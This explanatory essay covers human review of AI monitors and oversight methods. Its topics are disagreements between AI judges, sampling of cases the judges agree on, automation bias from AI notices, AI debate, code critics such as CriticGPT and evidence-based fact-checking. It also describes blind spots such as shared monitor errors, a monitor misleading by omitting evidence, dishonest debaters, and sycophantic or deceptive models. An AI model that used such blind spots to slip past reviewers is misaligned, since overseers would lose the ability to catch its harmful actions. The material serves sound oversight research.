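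Highlights alone made people miss more toxic comments. Carton and colleagues suggest that readers focused on the highlighted words and overlooked the rest. People were also less inclined to question the classifier when it had highlighted nothing. If a monitor highlights one part of an agent's command, a reviewer may likewise overlook a harmful part that isn't highlighted.

Explaining in a sentence why harmless-looking words are insulting may help reviewers more than highlighting the words. In *BiasX* (2023), an experiment with over 450 participants, people caught more subtly toxic posts when the screen described the prejudice that a post implied.

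### Two AI judges and 530 disagreements

A study of AI tutors shows what people may miss if they review only disagreements. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested whether tutors keep correcting a student's mistake after the student pushes back, for example by saying that a teacher's notes agree. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each checked 4,529 responses for sycophancy, which here means giving in and endorsing the mistake. GPT-5.2 flagged 120 responses and Claude flagged 634.

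The two researchers reviewed all 530 responses on which the judges disagreed and labelled 520 as violations. They also drew a random sample of 100 responses on which the judges agreed. Of these, 98 were usable, and the researchers changed ten from a pass to a violation.

The table extends that sample's result to all the responses both judges passed. It assumes that every disagreement was between a pass and a violation.

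| | Responses | Reviewed by people | Violations found | Estimated total violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagreed | 530 | 530 | 520 | 520 |
| Both passed | about 3,890 | 98 | 10 | about 400 |
| Both flagged | about 110 | few or none | – | about 110 |

On this estimate, people who reviewed only the disagreements would not see about 400 of roughly 1,030 violations. Kasneci and Kasneci report that 14.1% of responses were violations, but they corrected only the ten errors found in the sample. Applying the sample's error rate to all the agreed passes raises the figure to about 23%. With only 98 responses in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be from 19% to 29%.

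Reviewing the disagreements also added very little. A rule that counted a response as a violation if either judge flagged it would have matched the researchers on 520 of the 530 disagreements. Once a company knows that one of its monitors is usually right in disputes, it can settle them with a rule and spend the reviewers' time elsewhere. Here, reviewing 530 responses that both judges had passed would have found about 54 violations.

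The labels are open to question, however. The researchers settled them by discussion, and they do not report how often they agreed beforehand or whether they could see the judges' verdicts. They also wrote the definition of a violation, which depends on how much reassurance a tutor can offer before it stops correcting the student. GPT-5.2 may have applied a more lenient standard. It flagged none of the responses from the GPT-5.2 tutor, which looks like favouritism, but it also missed most of the violations by the Claude tutor. A firmer test would have outside reviewers label a mix of responses that the judges agreed on and responses that they disagreed on, without knowing which were which.

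### Sampling the cases on which monitors agree

Sending people only the cases on which monitors disagree cannot find errors that all the monitors share. Adding monitors does not necessarily solve this. Li and colleagues cite a study in which three other judges repeated nearly all of one judge's most confident errors. A company therefore also needs people to review a random sample of the cases its monitors agree are safe, to find shared errors and estimate how common they are.

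For agents, such a sample has to be large or well chosen. If reviewers find no dangerous actions in a random sample of 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If one in 10,000 actions that the monitors agree are safe is in fact dangerous, a sample of 300 will contain no dangerous actions 97% of the time. The company can sample irreversible actions more heavily and correct for this when it calculates the overall rate. It can also plant dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with its testers, although this reveals only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

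### Errors and questions on which people differ

In moderation, as in agent review, some disagreements come from errors and others from differing standards. If a post quotes a slur to condemn it, a classifier that overlooks the quotation marks makes an error. If members of a group jokingly use the slur about themselves, informed people may disagree about whether the post should stay. Kivlichan and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's uncertainty about unfamiliar posts, which more training data can reduce, from the uncertainty that comes from people reading the same comment differently, which more data cannot remove.

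Agreement between models is a poor sign that people would agree. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight vision models with people who had labelled the same pictures. The pictures were 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles and 3,572 faces showing emotions. The rank correlation between model disagreement and human disagreement was 0.32 for the animals and vehicles and 0.42 for the faces, where 1 would be a perfect match. All eight models agreed on 78% of the animal and vehicle photographs that divided people.

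The 78% figure overstates the problem, because about 50 people labelled each object picture and a single dissenter was enough for it to count as divided. Of the 5,044 pictures that divided people but not models, most of the models were wrong on only eight. A careless click by one person may explain many of these cases.

Errors and ambiguity need separate measures. For pictures of faces, disagreement between models was a weak guide to which ones people found ambiguous, but a useful warning of error. Among faces that divided people, most of the models chose the wrong emotion (one that differed from the most common human answer) on 36% of the faces where the models disagreed and 9% of those where they were unanimous.

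The reasons monitors give might help separate the two. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five copies of one language model judge 1,000 posts from a collection of hate-speech ratings. Each copy had different instructions, such as to prevent harm or to protect free expression. When the copies' votes split more evenly, people also tended to disagree more (a correlation of 0.34). Including whether the copies gave similar reasons raised the correlation to 0.41, which accounts for only about 17% of the variation in human disagreement.

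Wawer and Chudziak propose that when copies give similar reasons but reach different verdicts, the split may reveal a conflict of values. Their earlier results offer little support for singling out this pattern. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026), a study of 600 posts, disagreement between people averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the copies split for similar reasons and 0.75 when they split for different ones. Wawer and Chudziak also accept that missing context, unclear rules or careless labelling can cause disagreement, and that the models' output alone cannot show which is responsible.

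Asking the reviewers may work better. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), reviewers judged whether patients qualified for clinical trials. When their verdict differed from a reference panel's, they read the panel's reasoning and then chose to revise their verdict, stand by it, or call the case ambiguous because both readings were defensible. The instructions made clear that standing by a verdict was acceptable.

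Reviewers of agents could use similar answers, so that the company would know what to do next. Bachar and colleagues send posts with missing evidence to senior reviewers, and use posts that the policy does not cover to improve the policy. If two monitors disagree because the company has never decided whether agents may install software packages, a written rule would settle all such installations, while another review would settle only one. The rule would also keep reviewers from giving different answers to the same request.

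### Whether to tell reviewers why they got a case

No experiment appears to have tested whether reviewers decide better if they know a case reached them because monitors disagreed. The closest evidence comes from telling people an AI system was unsure. In the wildlife experiment, Bondi and colleagues showed each participant 20 pictures with each of four messages. The accuracy figures for the last two messages were calculated from averages they report.

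| Message with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

Telling people the AI had deferred helped, perhaps because they expected a hard picture and looked more carefully. Also showing them its prediction cancelled most of the benefit. Showing the prediction alone lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points on pictures the AI got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on pictures the AI got right.

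The message may help less in a real review queue. The AI had deferred on every picture, but participants saw the message on only half of them, so it may have drawn effort away from the other half. If a company sends reviewers only disagreements, every case will carry the same message, and reviewers will have no reason to treat any of them as special.

A notice can also mislead. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with severe breathing problems. An AI system gave a separate prediction for each of three possible causes. Some clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were mostly wrong.

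On the decisions where the system was likely to mislead, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw its predictions and 55% when it deferred. The fall from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant. But clinicians failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases when the system deferred, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have that disease, even though they had all confirmed that it did not mean this. Every clinician judged the cases without AI first, so tiredness may also have contributed.

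The best message in the wildlife experiment left out the AI's only prediction, whereas the clinicians in the other experiment still saw the AI's predictions for the other diseases. A notice that shows only that monitors disagree resembles the wildlife message more closely. A screen that shows two monitors' verdicts and a note that a third deferred is closer to what the clinicians saw, and a reviewer might take the missing verdict to mean that the third monitor found no problem.

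Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, propose giving the second radiologist no hint. When a radiologist rejects an AI finding that is urgent and probably right, the proposed system would ask another radiologist only whether the patient has the condition. The second radiologist would see some cases with the condition and some without it. The researchers expect this mix to reduce alert fatigue as well as bias, but they have not tested the proposal with radiologists.

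A neutral question also helps when reviewers audit a sample of cases on which the monitors agreed. If only disputed actions carry a notice, reviewers can tell which cases every monitor passed and may check those less carefully. A company could ask the same question about every action, such as whether it stays within what the user authorised, and reveal any disagreement only after the reviewer has answered. A test on planted cases, like the one suggested earlier, could show whether showing the notice before the reviewer answers helps.

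## AI debate and AI critics

Telling a reviewer that monitors disagree helps little if the reviewer could not judge the action even after a careful look. Scalable oversight is the study of how to help people judge work they could not easily check alone because it is too long, too technical or outside their knowledge. Two of its methods give the reviewer arguments instead of scores. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. An AI critic examines one piece of work and lists its faults.

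Most of the experiments used stories, factual claims or short programs. They resemble a security team's investigation more than a quick approval prompt.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. They assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is a debater's best strategy, because the opponent will expose anything false.

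Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate on questions about stories that the judge had not read:

1. The judge sees a question and two answers, one of them right, and estimates how likely each is.
2. The researchers assign one answer to each debater. Both debaters have the story, and each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's.
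3. The debaters then respond to each other in turn. They can quote short passages, and the software highlights quotations that match the story word for word.
4. After each round, the judge updates the estimates and can put questions to the debaters.
5. The judge either accepts a small penalty for another round or stops.

If *p* is the probability that the judge finally gives to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued the debate,

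judge's score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*

Raising *p* from 80% to 90% gains 0.17 points, enough to offset the penalty for three more rounds. Raising it from 80% to 82% gains less than 0.04, which is less than the penalty for one round. The judge therefore has a reason to stop when further argument is unlikely to help much.

Researchers assign the sides in a debate, so the debaters disagree on every question, even easy ones. Their disagreement doesn't indicate how uncertain the case is, unlike a split between monitors or the second classifier's opposite prediction in the hotel-review experiment. A debate can help reviewers only through its arguments and evidence. A company that adds a debate to a review screen should tell reviewers that the sides were assigned, because people in several earlier experiments took dissent as a reason to doubt the AI.

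### Three tests on reading comprehension

The first tests of debate found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges one argument for each of two answers. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added counter-arguments. People wrote all the arguments in both studies.

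Two later experiments had better results. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters, to debate and judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, as both debaters and selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts in a separate step.

| | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
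|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Up to five minutes per judgment | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Could the judge ask questions? | No | Yes | In one version |
| Debate compared with | The same kind of extracts, without arguments | One expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time | One AI expert, which defended the wrong answer half the time |
| Accuracy with debate | 72% | 84% | 88% |
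| Accuracy in the comparison | 75% | 74% | 78% |

The judges in the two-turn experiment could also abstain, and did so about 7% of the time. Their three-point drop with debate was not significant.

The studies' results differ partly because the story was hidden from some judges. Judges who can search the story themselves need less help than those who depend on the debaters for every fact. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so their accuracy had a lot of room to improve.

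The experiments also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues gave judges extracts from the story in both conditions, so they measured what arguments add to evidence. The later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate is wrong half the time, so they measured what an opponent adds. Their main comparisons did not include judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so the improvement may have come largely from the evidence the opponent presented.

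*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a kind of consultancy. But consultants in the experiments are right only half the time, and most assistants are right more often, so the experiments probably exaggerate debate's advantage over ordinary AI advice. They are more informative about review queues in which most flags are false alarms.

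Verified quotations alone did not protect judges from a dishonest expert. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined, yet in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence. In a debate, an opponent could supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round.

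The ten-point advantage of debate in that experiment was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy months after the debates began. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate did no better than consultancy (78% against 80%). GPT-4 repeated itself and was bad at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues used more persuasive AI debaters and found that debate clearly outperformed consultancy.

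Letting judges ask questions did not improve accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment. A company could therefore prepare a debate before the reviewer opens the case. But Khan and colleagues expect debate to work only if debaters can provide evidence that the judge can verify. Without such evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

### Debates about science in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The study had 507 participants across all its conditions, and about half started with a false belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements before and after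 the debate.

Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single AI adviser. But the debate group started lower, and its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if everyone in it had ignored the debate and guessed again at random. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference between 57.6% and 48.8%.

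Combining several judges' votes worked better. When Carro and colleagues reanalysed the answers as group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. Judges were also right more often when they were confident. Across the main debate and discussion groups, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A company could therefore send a reviewer's uncertain decisions to a colleague.

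Debate was less reliable when AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that uses a cheap model to settle disputes between monitors could make its decisions worse by giving that model longer arguments.

### AI critics of code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find faults in ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and recorded what they had done. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would earn high ratings.

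Each of CriticGPT's comments quotes the code it concerns. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files in a safe folder, so it checked that the file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT warned that a user could bypass the check with a symbolic link. A reviewer can test such a claim without trusting CriticGPT.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT itself had made, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons. A person had already noticed each of those bugs, so they were probably easier to find than the ones people overlook.

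CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims. The researchers could adjust this balance, just as one can adjust a monitor's threshold, but they did not know which setting would help reviewers most.

In another test, contractors began with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's own reviews, but contained fewer invented or trivial problems. Contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they mostly filtered out mistakes. The second readers in the French breast-screening experiment were likewise better at removing false alarms than at finding missed cancers.

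OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique visible, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison does not separate the effect of showing critiques from the effect of CriticGPT choosing which answers were reviewed again. The critiques may have helped contractors see real faults or persuaded them of faults that were not there.

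McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short pieces of code and did not investigate bugs spread over many lines, but the danger in an agent's session may be spread over many steps. The more recent *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) combines critics with debate to train models. A judge sees a proposed answer and a critic's argument about it, and the judge's decision becomes a training reward. The paper does not test whether the arguments help a human reviewer.

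### Verdicts and evidence in fact-checking

A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), compared the separate parts of an AI's advice. The researchers built a fact-checker from Gemini, Google's language model. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned from them and gave a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

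The researchers first combined AI and human ratings without showing people the AI's work. They ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority vote of online raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' vote was right more often (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the raters' votes on those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

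Next they tested what to show people for the low-confidence sentences. They used ten groups of about 72 people, and each group saw a different display or no AI output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups. The figure for wrong verdicts in the last row can be calculated from the other figures.

| Shown to raters | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
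|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. They had become better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, even though they did not see the verdicts.

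If raters always reacted as they did here, showing them the AI's verdict and reasoning would be more useful than showing the evidence alone only when the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was that accurate on the easy sentences, but the company could just accept its verdict on those. The best display therefore depends on which cases people review.

A wrong verdict shown with a confidence score, but without evidence or reasoning, also made raters significantly less accurate. The verdict alone had no significant effect. Raters relied too much on the fact-checker even though they knew it could make mistakes, its confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, and they were offered a bonus for accurate work. *Confirmation bias* warns that people are more likely to defer wrongly when they believe an AI system knows more than they do.

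One group saw a short form of debate, in which two complete fact-checks supported opposite verdicts. Raters in this group judged 64.9% of sentences correctly, not significantly different from the accuracy of raters with no help. They did not overrely on the AI, but they did not benefit when it was right. They had twice as much to read as any other group, so some may have ignored the fact-checks. The AI fact-checker had also not been trained to argue for both sides.

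In a follow-up, a majority vote of raters who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unassisted raters. But people from the earlier experiments could take part in the follow-up, so practice may explain part of the gain.

Once raters had more practice, the evidence stopped helping. Without assistance, they were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, and evidence did not change this significantly. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. A security team that reviews flags every day may need different help than a new reviewer does.

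### Assistance on safety tasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested other forms of assistance on tasks closer to agent review. The team was led from Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind researchers founded to continue this work. The team collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including plans by AI agents, some of them unsafe, and conversations in which a model might be deceiving the user.

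People working alone made different mistakes from the AI. A majority of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3%. At least one of the two, the majority or Sonnet, was right on 78.0%. A second AI would have added less, because Sonnet's errors were more strongly correlated with Gemini's (0.60) than people's errors were with a model's (about 0.41).

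Assistance removed part of this advantage. One version showed people up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence score. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on items Sonnet got right but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items it got wrong. In another version, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. People's accuracy on items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

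The results for agents' plans are the most relevant to flagged actions. People working alone recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of assistance, but people were better at recognising safe plans with assistance. The plans came from a benchmark for agents that control robots, and only 11 people judged them without assistance. The researchers collected data for the conditions in separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random, so some of the difference may reflect who took part.

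Listing alternatives was not enough to make people consider them. On the deception task, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they were not deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer may have had a more convincing reason.

Choosing between the human and AI answers afterwards did not help much either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even when they used the test items to pick the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or AI alone, whichever was more accurate. They suggest testing assistance that gives evidence without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did, but have not done so on these tasks.

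### The time each kind of help takes

Arguments and evidence take much longer to read than bare scores. The times below come from different tasks, so they show only roughly how much longer.

| What people had | Task | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier's prediction | Judging an online comment | 12 seconds, or 2 more than without it |
| Two arguments with extracts | Reading comprehension | 73 seconds |
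| Counter-arguments as well | Reading comprehension | 56 seconds more |
| Search results and quotations | Fact-checking a sentence | About 4 minutes |
| Debates or consultancies | Reading comprehension | At least 9 minutes |

The first row comes from Carton and colleagues' experiment on toxic comments, and the next two are medians from Parrish and colleagues' pilot. The fact-checking figure is based on the 14.8 ratings per hour that people with the evidence completed. Unassisted raters in the first round completed 25.2 per hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, but they had easier sentences. The last row is the thousand or more hours that Khan and colleagues' judges worked, divided by their 6,476 judgments.

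More time did not guarantee better decisions. In the fact-checking study, every display slowed raters down. Search results without selected quotations took the longest but did not improve accuracy, so the useful part of the AI's work seems to be selecting the relevant passage. Shi and colleagues also found that large increases in time did not consistently make people more accurate.

For the directory deletion, a score of 0.9 takes a moment to read but gives the reviewer nothing to check. A reason takes a few seconds and helps the reviewer see where to look. The link, with a list of the files it leads to, takes longer, but the reviewer can open it without relying on the monitor's judgment.

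*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* identifies two ways a check can fail. It may pass a false claim, or the person may carry it out incorrectly. If each happens at most 5% of the time, a false claim gets past the check at most 10% of the time. A company could estimate both rates for a check such as opening a link, but estimating them for a reviewer's general impression of a paragraph is much harder.

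Evidence can also mislead by omission. A monitor could show ten harmless files from the directory and leave out the link. Debate partly remedies this, because the company can ask a second model to look for evidence against the first model's conclusion. The reviewer might then need to see only the two strongest pieces of evidence, not the full exchange.

A security team could spend four minutes reviewing a paused deletion, but a programmer who spent that long on each of fifty prompts would need more than three hours. Ordinary software could do some of the review before the prompt appears by following every link in the directory and listing any files outside the project. The programmer would then have a specific fact to check, and the list would not depend on the monitors' scores.
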